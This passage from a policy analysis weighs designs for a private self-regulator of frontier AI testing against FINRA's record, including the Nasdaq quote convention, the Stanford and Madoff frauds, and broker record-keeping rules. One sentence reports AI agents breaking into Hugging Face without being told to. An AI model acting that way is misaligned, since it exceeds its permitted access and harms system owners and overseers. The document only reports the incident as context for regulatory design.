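The Cato Institute would instead have Congress charter several private bodies, each specializing in one kind of risk and overseen by an agency that already works on it. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The private bodies would develop and run tests. The agencies would set minimum requirements, compare the bodies' results and step in when a body kept missing serious risks. CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, would keep all the agencies informed and decide the few questions that need a single answer.

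| Task | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Research, testing methods, tests and audits | Competing private bodies |
| Provisional certificates and recommended fixes | A hybrid public-private body, using published criteria |
| Capability thresholds and the minimum standard for tests | CAISI |
| Forced disclosure, penalties, suspensions and exclusion from the market | A federal agency, or a private body whose decisions take effect only after prompt agency review |

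Under this plan, the private bodies could update technical standards continuously. A developer with a minor problem could get a provisional certificate and a deadline to fix it. Only a decision to block a model or impose another serious penalty would need elaborate procedures. Congress would set deadlines for the agency's review, decide whether a developer could release the model with temporary safeguards during an appeal, and choose a court to hear challenges to exclusion.

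The plan may not fully avoid this dilemma. The Cato Institute treats voluntary testing methods as less of a constitutional problem than fines or bans. But if a failed test leads an agency to block a model, the test is no longer just advice. A developer could then argue that the agency must approve each change to the test, which would bring back the delay.

General-purpose models are also hard to oversee through bodies that each cover a single domain. One model can help with both hacking and biology, so several bodies would have to test it, and it could not be released until the slowest had finished. The Cato Institute lists loss of control among the real risks of frontier AI but does not assign it to any body or agency. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone telling them to, and a cybersecurity body able to study their methods might not be the right one to investigate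 why they attempted the break-in.

Competition between evaluators could lead to better tests. It could also let developers look for the most lenient evaluator, a danger that the Cato Institute admits and would limit with CAISI's minimum standard. That would be a demanding role for CAISI at present. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the office was believed to have lost influence in disputes within the administration. The same instability would be a problem for Thomas's plan to build his supervisor around CAISI.

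Supporters of a single SRO can also reply that it only needs to be faster than a government agency. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends the model by arguing that frontier AI "moves on a different clock than conventional federal rulemaking." Since the SEC often approves even FINRA's major rule changes within months, an AI SRO could be slower than Thomas first hoped and still be faster than an agency working alone. It would also keep its industry funding and high salaries however closely the government supervised it. The Cato Institute has weakened the argument that an SRO would be fast, but the other arguments for one do not depend on speed.

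### Problems FINRA never had

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) says that a FINRA-like body under the SEC could be reasonable, but that whether it lasts will depend on five unresolved questions. It was written by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer; Elham Tabassi, formerly chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology; and Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank.

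One problem is independence. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued bonds paid for the ratings, so an agency that gave low ratings risked losing customers. FINRA relies on the majority of public governors on its board to prevent this, but public governors can develop conflicts of interest too. Since Nguyen and colleagues wrote in July, FINRA has asked the SEC to let it end that majority.

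The comparison with rating agencies fits some proposals better than others. A developer could switch to a friendlier evaluator under the White House accord, in which each company hires its own auditor, and perhaps under the Cato Institute's competing bodies, but not under a single compulsory SRO.

National security is a newer problem. Nguyen and colleagues say that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, but a test of a frontier model might show how to carry out a serious cyberattack. An evaluator with early access to every developer's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. Too much secrecy could turn the evaluator into an arm of the intelligence services, without their usual protections. Too much caution about dangerous findings could mean that the United States first learns of a capability from an adversary.

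The evaluator would also need legitimacy abroad and at home. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to hesitate to accept the verdicts of an industry-funded American body. They also doubt that the public would trust tests that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Gondwe adds that countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia may care about failures in local languages and dependence on foreign cloud services, which an American security regulator could easily overlook. Kahn is more hopeful because many countries rely in practice on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines. But that agency is a public body, so its standing abroad is weak evidence of how other governments would treat a private one.

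Access to AI models and the talent to test them are scarce. Today developers decide for each release whether outsiders may test the model, and they usually require testers to sign a confidentiality agreement. Even a fully independent evaluator may see only what the developer chooses to show. Most people who know how to test these models well work in the private sector.

Measurement may be the hardest problem. A FINRA examiner can check whether a brokerage kept a required document, but evaluators have no settled science for judging whether a frontier model is dangerous. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, their scores no longer distinguish them. Evaluators often do not report the uncertainty in their results, and a model can change after it has passed an evaluation.

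Nguyen and colleagues would therefore split the work into three parts, with separate organizations and separate money:

- **Specifications:** Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining what counts as "safe" and "tested."
- **Infrastructure:** Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering body MLCommons, so that different evaluators' results were comparable.
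- **Evaluation:** Institutions with a record of public-interest work would test the models. For example, the research organization RAND could contribute its experience with classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

Each developer would sign a multiyear agreement that tied its funding to access, including access to models it used only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests. The public would see unclassified ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. Scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules would make evaluation a profession instead of a step toward a job at a developer. Allied governments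 and public-interest groups would have reserved seats.

Thomas's July design already deals with some of this, including access to internal models and professional licenses. Thomas wants developers to have a direct role in writing the standards. Nguyen and colleagues disagree and want no industry money to influence the standards, but they don't name another source of funds. They also leave a problem with evaluators' pay, since a nonprofit would struggle to match what developers pay their engineers.

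The nuclear industry offers some support for Thomas's point about expertise. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has experts from each company inspect the others' plants. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a Los Angeles Times op-ed by a member of the institute's advisory board, says this worked because the industry supplied its best experts, and that review by people who don't know what to look for "can be worse than nothing." But the institute's job is to help companies learn about risks, which is separate from setting binding rules and imposing penalties. The writer also doubts that AI companies would lend their key employees and doubts that government can still credibly threaten to step in.

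Google would start modestly, by auditing whether developers follow their own procedures, and the weak state of measurement makes that look more reasonable. Nguyen and colleagues similarly want early certificates to cover a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring, because a single test result means too little. Thomas's biology test could lead to a model's suspension, so it would have to be much more reliable. But an audit like Google's could pass a developer whose procedures are poor, as long as the developer follows them.

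Nguyen and colleagues say that these open questions are no reason to delay. They want a small coalition that includes civil society and measurement experts to work with government and the developers on a fuller design.

### A set path to mandatory rules

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first choose whether to submit a model for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, they could become mandatory for models distributed in the United States. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who directs research at the nonprofit LawZero, criticized the voluntary start, though he understood the practical case for it. Kahn quotes him as saying that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" from a voluntary to a mandatory system. Bengio also wants independent auditors to check whether companies meet the standards.

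His objection matters because Hassabis's condition might never be met. Someone has to decide that the tests are effective, and the companies that would then lose their freedom to opt out could always point to another flaw, often a real one given the state of measurement.

The reply is mostly political. The Trump administration has said repeatedly that it does not want to license AI models, so Kahn thinks it is most likely to approve a plan that starts as voluntary. He concludes that FINRA may not be the best model but might be the closest to it that this administration will allow. He wrote that in July, before the November elections made a federal law more likely.

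Congress could also meet much of Bengio's demand without waiting for better tests, by requiring developers to take a test before requiring them to pass it. It could make every frontier developer give evaluators access from a fixed date, and add the power to block releases later, as the tests improved. Developers could no longer opt out, and a flawed test would not yet keep a safe model off the market.

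### Six points in dispute

Evidence from finance, or a closer look at the law, can help with six of these disagreements:

1. Warren and Bennett think FINRA is too soft on large brokerages, while supporters of an AI SRO expect it to punish the companies that belong to it.
2. Thomas would let the SRO's staff look into all of a developer's work and Google would give auditors a fixed set of documents, so it matters whether compulsory record-keeping exposes misconduct that firms would rather hide.
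3. Gondwe wants the public to see summaries of audit findings and Google wants the audit reports to stay confidential, a choice that depends partly on whether public records change how firms behave.
4. SAFA's founders are prepared to start without a public supervisor, while Steele thinks self-regulation can't replace public oversight.
5. Thomas expects developers to accept common rules as brokerages do, but developers may have weaker reasons to comply if they do not believe that government will step in.
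6. Thomas thinks a private body could lawfully penalize developers under a strong supervisor, while the Cato Institute would make coercive decisions depend on a federal agency.

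## Whether self-regulators punish their own members

Senator Warren and Brad Bennett both accuse FINRA of being lenient with the firms that fund it. Economic theory predicts some leniency from any body that serves its members, and also predicts that a public supervisor can remove much of that leniency.

### A model of lenient enforcement

Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty set out the theory in "Self-Regulation and Government Oversight" (2005). In "Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight" (2014), Van Koten and Ortmann turned the 2005 model into a laboratory game, whose numbers make the argument easier to follow.

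A client gives a broker money to invest, and only the broker sees how the investment does. If it does well, the broker can claim that it did badly and keep the difference. The client has two protections. The SRO may investigate the broker and fine them for lying, or the client can pay the broker a success fee for reporting a good result, large enough that lying is not worth the risk. Fines cost the client less, but they deter lying only if the SRO investigates often enough.

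The SRO first sets the penalties and the share of bad reports it will investigate. Clients then work out the smallest fee that will keep a broker honest, and decide whether to invest or put their money elsewhere. The less the SRO investigates, the more clients must pay. No broker can undercut the others by offering stricter policing, because the SRO's policy covers them all. Lax enforcement therefore gives market power to brokers who otherwise compete with one another.

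In the game's main version, a good investment returns 200, a bad one returns 20, and one in four is good. Each investigation costs the SRO 10, which clients cover through an upfront charge. Clients could earn from 5 to 105 elsewhere. The table shows three rates of investigation when the government does not intervene. The payoffs come from Van Koten and Ortmann, and the fees and shares of clients follow from their assumptions. The two payoff columns use different scales, so payoffs can be compared only within a column.

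| Bad reports investigated | Success fee | Clients who invest | SRO's payoff (brokers' gains) | Government's payoff (clients' gains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | 83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

With no investigations, brokers take the whole gain from a good investment and most clients stay away. The self-regulatory organization does best at an investigation rate of 32 percent. At that rate, its members earn less from each client but attract more clients. Clients do much better at a rate of 67 percent.

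Suppose the government can investigate too, at a cost of 40 each time because it knows less about the industry. It sees the SRO's rate before it chooses its own. If the SRO stays at 32 percent, the government adds another 32 percent. The success fee then falls to about 23, some clients stay away because of the cost of the public investigations, and the SRO's payoff drops from 17 to 10. If the SRO instead investigates 67 percent, which is just enough to keep the government out, its payoff is 11, so it chooses the higher rate.

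The threat has this effect in six of the game's eight versions. In the other two, the SRO does better by keeping its low rate and letting the government add investigations, even though these cost more. Van Koten and Ortmann report that their experiment supports the model's predictions. But the participants could see every payoff in a table, which no real regulator can do, so the experiment tests whether people follow these incentives once they know them.

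The model also assumes that an SRO cares only about its members' profits, that an investigation always uncovers the truth, and that clients know how often the SRO investigates. The government must want to protect clients and be able to see what the SRO is doing. An earlier model by Gehrig and Jost (1995) was less favorable to self-regulation, but Van Koten and Ortmann point out that it treated government oversight as free.

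In the games analyzed in *Self-regulation and meta-regulation*, the result can depend on whether the SRO and the government act in turn or at the same time. In one bad outcome, the SRO leaves all the policing to the government. Fairly light supervision can prevent this, as long as someone checks that the SRO carries out the policy it announced.

Stricter investigation by a self-regulatory organization (SRO) doesn't always help customers. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) models a market where customers can also punish brokers by damaging their reputations. In the model, the SRO's investigations can displace this punishment and leave customers worse off.

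The largest gap in the 2005 model, when applied to AI, is that it assumes the victims of misconduct are clients. Its SRO investigates a little even without government oversight, because otherwise clients would take their money elsewhere. Many of the people a dangerous AI model might harm are not the developer's customers, so they have no business to withdraw. Without government oversight, an AI SRO would therefore have even less reason to investigate than the SRO in the 2005 model.

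### The Nasdaq dealers

In the early 1990s NASD, FINRA's predecessor, both owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market. Competing dealers quoted one price for buying each stock and a higher price for selling it. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, called the spread, was a cost to investors. Prices generally moved in eighths of a dollar, so the spread on most stocks could be as narrow as 12.5 cents.

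Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, studied 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20 1/8 or $20 3/8, which kept the spread between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them at the quoted prices would lose at least $250. Competition might have cut that loss to $125. Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, which raised the possibility that dealers were colluding without an explicit agreement.

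Newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. On May 27, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using many more odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half, according to Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* Apple's dealers did the same on the next trading day. Publicity may not have been the only cause, because a senior NASD executive had urged dealers to narrow their spreads at a meeting on May 24. Still, since the dealers nearly halved their spreads almost overnight, they probably had not needed the wider ones to cover their costs.

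Some economists rejected the charge of collusion. Godek's *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (1996) attributes the pattern to "preference trading." Brokers often sent an order to a dealer they had chosen in advance, who filled it at the best price anyone was quoting. A dealer who offered a better price might therefore win little extra business. Godek found that stocks' economic characteristics explained which ones lacked odd-eighth quotes.

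The SEC's 1996 report on NASD and the Nasdaq market included evidence that price data could not provide. SEC staff reviewed thousands of hours of recordings from traders' telephone lines and took testimony from traders. They learned of a convention that if dealers in a stock set their own buying and selling prices at least 75 cents apart, they were supposed to quote that stock only in quarters of a dollar. Dealers who broke the convention received phone calls complaining about it, and other dealers sometimes refused to trade with them.

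Preference trading could explain why a dealer saw little point in quoting a better price. But the calls show that dealers also pressured anyone who tried. On Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public could not see, dealers used odd and even eighths about equally for the same stocks. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, but the SEC thought the convention harmed investors whether or not there was one.

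NASD had known about the problem for years. In June 1990 its Trading Committee discussed the convention and the phone calls, then decided that a traders' trade association should handle the matter. In 1992 a senior executive described the peer pressure in a memo to top management and recommended that NASD protect dealers who offered better prices. When *Forbes* reported the calls in 1993, the same executive told colleagues, "I believe this to be true." NASD never opened a proper investigation. After Christie and Schultz published their findings, it issued denials and sponsored research to discredit them.

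The dealers had a great deal of control over NASD's enforcement. They were heavily represented on committees that could stop the staff from bringing a case and that judged the cases that went ahead. NASD even asked member firms to rate its examiners. Meanwhile, it devoted substantial resources to policing smaller brokerages that used an automated system the dealers disliked. In 1994 those brokerages filed several thousand complaints that dealers had refused to honor their quoted prices. A NASD committee ruled out disciplinary action on most of the complaints, using criteria that conflicted with NASD's own rule.

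The SEC counted NASD's formal cases against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the larger brokerages.

| Violation | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to honor a quote | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Quoting too wide a spread | 4 | 17 | 19 | 65 | 44 |
| Breaking trade-reporting rules | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

NASD brought more cases over quotes and trade reports in 1995, after learning that the SEC was worried about both. It also brought more cases over wide spreads as public criticism grew, but these did little about the underlying problem because the rule on wide spreads did not address the convention.

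This partly supports the DeMarzo model. NASD enforced its rules more often once the government took an interest. But the SEC had held broad powers over NASD since 1975, and NASD still did not investigate in 1990 or 1992. In the model, the government can see how often the SRO investigates. The SEC, however, did not open its formal inquiry until the fall of 1994, after two academics had published their findings and investors had sued. The SEC admitted that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market.

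The SEC censured NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. NASD gave its board a non-industry majority, which FINRA now wants to end, and moved regulation into a separate subsidiary. Dealers lost the power to decide which cases the staff could bring. Legally trained officers would preside over hearings, although industry members would still make up most of each panel. NASD also promised to spend an extra $100 million over five years on staff and surveillance, including a record of every order from arrival to execution.

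The remedy also changed how the market worked, through new order-handling rules that took effect in stages from January 20, 1997. The most significant change, according to Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003), was that dealers' prices on systems such as Instinet now counted toward Nasdaq's best public price. Dealers could no longer offer one another better prices there without affecting what the public paid.

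### Stanford and Madoff

FINRA also missed two of the largest investment frauds in American history. After the frauds collapsed, its board asked four public governors to find out why FINRA had missed them.

R. Allen Stanford's brokerage sold certificates of deposit from his offshore bank. Between 2003 and 2005, NASD received credible warnings from at least five sources that the certificates might be fraudulent, according to FINRA's 2009 special review. In one of them, a five-page letter, the SEC's Fort Worth office explained why the bank's stated investment strategy could not have produced such high and steady returns. NASD's Dallas staff cut their investigation short because they doubted that the certificates were securities under federal law. They fined the brokerage $10,000 for advertising violations.

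FINRA began investigating the certificates as a possible fraud in January 2008, but its senior managers in Washington did not see the Fort Worth letter until that December. Customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004 and about $7.2 billion by the time the SEC shut the program down in February 2009.

The governors blamed weak training, confusion about FINRA's authority, and poor records of what staff had told each other and the SEC. FINRA had no central database of complaints, so no employee saw all the warnings together. This sounds more like incompetence than favoritism, but the review was poorly suited to finding favoritism. The governors' lawyers interviewed only current FINRA employees, and the board had not asked for conclusions about individuals. The SEC was also slow to act on Stanford. It closed the program more than three years after its office wrote the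 letter.

Bernard Madoff's fraud lasted for decades and cost investors an estimated $64 billion. FINRA or NASD had examined his brokerage at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. The special review found no sign that anyone had warned FINRA about him. Madoff ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA had no power to regulate. He kept it on a separate floor with separate bank accounts, and told FINRA that his firm had no customer accounts.

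FINRA could still have found clues. Its examiners saw large, regular payments from Madoff to a related brokerage that brought him investors, but did not investigate them. In 2006 Madoff's firm registered as an investment adviser in a database that FINRA ran for the SEC, but FINRA's examiners had no direct access to those entries. The review's broadest criticism was that FINRA relied almost entirely on what firms told it. The governors wanted examiners to check some of this information with outsiders, such as banks unconnected to the firm.

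The SEC did have authority over investment advisers, and it also missed Madoff's fraud. Its examiners never obtained trading data from an independent source to check the volumes on his client statements. The SEC's inspector general (2009) concluded that doing so would probably have exposed his fictitious trades, and consultants repeated parts of the examinations to show how. The consultants also found that examiners had improperly closed the cases with many questions unanswered.

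The Madoff case is weak evidence against self-regulation in particular, since public examiners also trusted the firm too much. An AI inspector, public or private, could make the same mistake by accepting a developer's test results without running any tests. The Stanford case is stronger evidence against the SRO, because NASD had the warnings, including one from its own supervisor, and still settled for a small fine.

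### Sanctions and restricted firms

Sanctions have become rarer since the 2000s. Each year from 2004 to 2008, FINRA and its predecessors on average expelled 21 firms, barred 433 individuals and obtained $105 million in restitution. The annual averages for 2020 to 2025 were about three firms, 215 individuals and $25 million. Membership fell too, from 4,895 firms at the end of 2008 to about 3,200, but expulsions fell faster, from roughly four a year for every 1,000 member firms to one. Bars fell by half even though the number of registered individuals barely changed.

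These figures are consistent with Bennett's complaint but don't prove it. The worst firms may have left the industry, and some misconduct may have moved to investment advisers, which FINRA doesn't regulate. In the DeMarzo model, a regulator that investigates enough has nobody to punish, because no broker finds it worthwhile to lie.

FINRA's restricted-firm rule is just as hard to judge. The rule took effect in 2022 and covers brokerages with far more complaints, sanctions and similar events than other firms of their size. FINRA can make a restricted firm set aside money that the firm cannot withdraw without permission. A firm that meets the numerical test can contest being restricted, and can avoid the restriction once by cutting staff.

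FINRA restricted no firms in the rule's first year, while SLCG found at least 13 that it thought qualified for restriction. FINRA may have been too lenient, or the threat of restriction may have persuaded some firms to let risky brokers go. FINRA could help settle which explanation is right by publishing how many firms met the numerical test each year and why it released each one.

### Why the SEC kept self-regulation

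The SEC has reviewed self-regulation several times and kept it. In 1963 its staff published a large study of the securities markets. The study found dealers outside the exchanges who refused to honor quotes, shared customers' information and set wide spreads through committees. The 1996 report described several of the same practices, which thirty years of supervision had not ended.

The 1996 report still defended self-regulation. The SEC argued that people in the industry understand its complexities and can respond quickly to new problems. It also argued that an SRO adds to the government's resources and can hold firms to ethical standards higher than the law requires. But the SEC attached the condition that an SRO keep itself fully informed about what happens in the market and investigate it vigilantly, which NASD had just failed to do.

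In 2004 the SEC asked for public comment on alternatives, including a single SRO for the whole industry and direct regulation by the SEC. Three years later, the merger that created FINRA brought the policing of brokerages under one private body. This history shows that the SEC found self-regulation useful enough to repair, but not that the SEC would have done the job worse. An agency with a limited budget has reason to delegate work even if it could do it just as well.

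At the time of the 2009 review, FINRA received about 25,000 complaints, tips and similar items a year and sent about 5,000 of them to its district offices. It also carried out more than 2,100 routine examinations a year. FINRA told the Senate that in 2008 it had completed over 6,500 examinations prompted by specific concerns. But Stanford's brokerage went through several of FINRA's examinations. The governors concluded that routine examinations were a poor way to find complex frauds, and recommended giving fraud cases priority.

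The argument that self-regulation is cheaper also has limits. In the main version of Van Koten and Ortmann's game, an SRO can investigate for a quarter of what the government pays, but they chose that ratio for the experiment. A private body may be cheaper if it understands the industry better, but it would have to use that knowledge, and NASD knew about the dealers' convention long before the SEC did.

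Data on late trade reports suggest that private regulators can differ greatly. From February to December 1994, dealers marked at least 3.6 percent of Nasdaq trades as reported late. The figure was 0.09 percent on the New York Stock Exchange, which also regulated itself under the SEC. The comparison is imperfect because the two markets handled trades differently and many of Nasdaq's delays came from firms' computer systems. Even so, a 40-fold gap suggests that it matters a lot how a regulator operates, as well as whether it is private.

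A good comparison between private and public enforcement would need similar firms under each system. The SEC and FINRA usually have different powers and take different cases, so their penalty counts are weak evidence of which is stricter. The laboratory game avoids this problem by giving both regulators the same brokers, but its results depend on the costs and motives that the researchers built in.

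### A regulator with a dozen members

An SRO for frontier AI might have about a dozen members, while FINRA has over 3,000. FINRA can expel a small brokerage with little effect on its own budget or the market. If a dozen AI developers paid equal fees, each would provide about 8 percent of the SRO's budget, and suspending one could take a widely used model off the market. Thomas's charge on computing power would reduce a developer's leverage over the budget, but the SRO would still hesitate to suspend a company whose model was so widely used.

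A small membership could also make it easier for companies to protect one another. Nasdaq had 512 dealer firms in 1995, but the average stock had only 11 dealers. Traders in the same stock dealt with each other repeatedly, so they could notice who had broken the convention and retaliate. AI developers could similarly agree, even tacitly, not to report one another's safety failures.

On the other hand, a small SRO could know its members much better. In 2008, FINRA's largest examination group had about 560 examiners for about 4,800 firms, or one examiner for every eight or nine firms. An AI SRO with 50 examiners and 12 members could assign four examiners to each developer. Rivals would also have the expertise to recognize a violation, and Thomas expects that some company will always gain from enforcement. At Nasdaq, though, smaller brokerages filed thousands of complaints against the dealers,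 and a NASD committee set most of them aside. The AI SRO's staff would therefore need the power to open a case without the members' consent.

Better data could settle part of the argument about leniency. The SEC could re-examine a random sample of brokerages soon after FINRA examines them, then publish how many serious violations FINRA missed and whether it missed more at large firms. SEC staff once did something similar with trade reports. In a sample of Nasdaq trades between brokerages in 1994, they found that 6.7 percent were reported late and not marked as late. NASD already had the data that revealed these violations, yet it brought only three trade-reporting cases against the larger firms that year.

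With only a dozen developers, there would be too few cases for averages to be reliable. An AI SRO could instead log every credible warning, recording when it arrived, who decided how to respond and when the SRO acted. The supervisor could audit the log and repeat a random selection of the SRO's safety tests. Such a log at NASD would have shown a warning in June 1990 and no investigation for the next four years.

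## Whether compulsory record-keeping exposes misconduct

Inspectors can only read what a developer wrote down and kept, whether they see a fixed set of documents, as Google proposes, or all of the developer's work, as Thomas would prefer. For American brokerages, the law rather than the firm determines which records to create, how long to keep them, and how to store them so that nobody can secretly change them.

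### What brokerages must keep

These duties come from public law. In the 1934 Act, Congress gave the SEC power to decide which records brokerages must keep, and the SEC used it to write two main rules. Rule 17a-3 lists the records a brokerage must create, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long it must preserve them.

Rule 17a-3 starts with the blotter, an "itemized daily record of all purchases and sales of securities" (as reproduced in Chan Robles' *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*). It also covers ledgers, the terms and time of each customer order, and written complaints. Rule 17a-4 adds documents that a firm produces in its work, especially its messages. The retention periods below come from the official text, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*.

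| Record | Minimum time a brokerage must keep it |
|---|---|
| Daily record of trades, and ledgers | 6 years |
| Business messages sent and received, including internal memos | 3 years |
| Internal audit working papers | 3 years |
| Compliance manuals, including every revision | 3 years after the firm stops using them |
| Terms on which a customer opened an account | 6 years after the account closes |
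| Reports that review unusual activity in customer accounts | 18 months |
| Minute books and corporate charter | The life of the firm and of any successor |

Firms must keep trading records and messages easily accessible for the first two years. A firm that leaves the business must still keep its records for the rest of the required period. The rule on messages covers any that relate to the firm's "business as such", including a text about a trade that a broker sends from a personal phone.

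A brokerage that stores records electronically can protect them either by using a format that nobody can overwrite or erase, or by keeping a time-stamped audit trail of every change. Suppose a broker emails a client on March 3 and a manager deletes a sentence from the stored copy on March 10. The audit trail must show the deletion and its date, identify the manager where applicable, and allow an examiner to recreate the original email. The system must also check automatically that it is storing records completely and accurately, and the firm needs a backup or an equivalent.

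The SEC, state regulators and any SRO the firm belongs to can inspect the records, and the firm must be ready to produce them immediately. A senior executive or an outside company must promise in writing to supply the records if the firm fails to. A cloud company that holds the records must also promise in writing to let the SEC see them. These promises matter most when a firm has something to hide or has collapsed.

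FINRA examines whether firms follow the SEC's rules, publishes interpretations of those rules, and adds its own duties with the SEC's approval. On October 15, 2026, for example, the SEC approved a FINRA rule that lets brokerages show projected returns to some investors. National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns* reports that firms will have to record where each projection came from.

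FINRA has also proposed using records in place of advance approval. At present, a senior person at the firm must approve most material for ordinary investors before anyone uses it. According to Mondaq's *FINRA Seeks To Modernize Rule 2210*, a July 2026 proposal would let firms decide which material needs this approval, provided they write down their procedures and keep evidence that they followed them. That would save time, but FINRA would more often discover a misleading advertisement after customers had seen it. If an AI model is dangerous, discovering the problem after its release could be too late to prevent harm.

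The SEC argues in its *3235-0279 Supporting Statement* (2025) that the basic burden is modest because any prudent person in the business would keep most of these books anyway. This is more convincing for ledgers than for years of chat messages. The rules may also change. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that the agency is considering revising brokers' record-keeping duties.

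### Messages on personal phones

The largest test of the duty to keep messages came when the SEC found that staff across the industry were discussing business by text and WhatsApp on phones that their firms did not archive. The first resulting case, in December 2021, was against JPMorgan's brokerage, which paid the SEC $125 million. When SEC staff requested documents for other investigations, the firm had often failed to search employees' personal phones. JPMorgan admitted that, because messages were missing, investigators had gone without evidence, in some cases for long periods.

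The SEC then asked other firms about their practices, and many of the firms collected messages from a sample of employees' phones. Investigators needed the phones because an archive contains no sign of a message that never entered it, so an examiner who looked only at the archive could have found it well run.

BCLP's *SEC off channel communications enforcement sweep continues* quotes figures showing that the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and obtained over $2 billion in penalties by the end of its 2024 fiscal year. More than 70 of those firms and over $600 million of the penalties came in that year. In one group of 26 firms, which together paid $392.75 million, three had reported themselves. Seward & Kissel put the penalties for those three at $5.5 million, $4.5 million and $1.6 million. The other 23 paid an average of about $16.6 million. The SEC said the three paid less because they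 had come forward, but the firms differed in size and conduct, so the gap isn't a precise measure of the discount.

Some gaps in the archive were accidental rather than the result of employees avoiding it. IQ-EQ's *SEC's off-channel communication enforcement continues* describes a firm whose phone company mistakenly enabled texting on about 1,700 phones. About 330,000 messages were not archived, and the firm had never tested whether its controls worked. An AI developer could lose records in the same way if it launched a new internal tool without connecting it to the logging system.

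The SEC brought another 12 cases in January 2025, against nine investment advisers and three brokerages. White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* predicted that the change of administration might end the campaign. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results* describes such cases as absent from that fiscal year's results, although the January cases fell within it. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) report that in April 2026 the SEC criticized its previous leaders for relying on novel legal theories in this area. Rule 17a-4 still requires firms to keep the messages, but the SEC has become less willing to punish firms that don't.

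The SEC penalized firms for missing records without having to show that anyone had cheated a customer. Critics can object to this, but the missing messages might have been the evidence of cheating. If a regulator had to prove harm before punishing a firm for losing records, the firms that lost the most records would be the safest from punishment. The penalties are therefore evidence that the record-keeping rule was widely broken, but they provide very little information about how much other misconduct the messages would have revealed.

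There is better evidence that recorded conversations can expose misconduct when the recordings survive. Without recordings of traders' phone lines, the SEC would have had much more trouble proving that Nasdaq dealers pressured one another over prices. Madoff is the opposite case, because the client statements he produced were false to begin with, and a tamper-proof archive would have preserved them without correcting them.

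### The Consolidated Audit Trail

One way to deal with false records is to collect the same facts from several firms. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders in US stocks and listed options, does this for trading. The stock exchanges and FINRA built it together on the SEC's instructions.

For decades, regulators asked brokerages about trades on paper forms called "blue sheets". An electronic version followed in the late 1980s, but it covers only completed trades, so it can't reveal spoofing, in which a trader places and cancels orders to mislead others about demand. The 1996 settlement over the Nasdaq dealers forced NASD to build a record of orders on its own market, and a group of options exchanges had to build one after a settlement in 2000. Investigators who wanted to follow trading across markets still had to combine records in different formats, which was slow and caused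 errors.

The problem became urgent after the "flash crash" of 2010, when stock indices briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value. In 2012 the SEC ordered the self-regulatory organizations (SROs) to plan a single audit trail. It approved their plan in 2016, and the SROs declared the system complete on July 15, 2024, twelve years after the order.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains how the audit trail works. Every firm that handles an order reports what it did and gives the order an identifier. The database links these identifiers, so an investigator can follow the order from the customer's broker to the exchange and then to its execution or cancellation. A coded customer number also lets the investigator follow one person's trading across several brokerages. If one firm's report is false, it may not match the next firm's.

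The CAT has helped to expose at least one alleged fraud. In December 2022 the SEC accused two men of a $47 million front-running scheme. Front-running means trading ahead of a large order that one knows is coming. One man worked for a firm that placed such orders. The other traded before or during them and closed his positions once the price had moved. Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group that wants to keep the CAT, quotes the SEC's announcement that its staff used the database "to uncover" the suspicious trading. The case shows how the CAT can find misconduct that the older systems would have missed, though one case can't show how often it does. Each trade would have looked ordinary alone, and the pattern appeared only when investigators lined up the two parties' orders by time.

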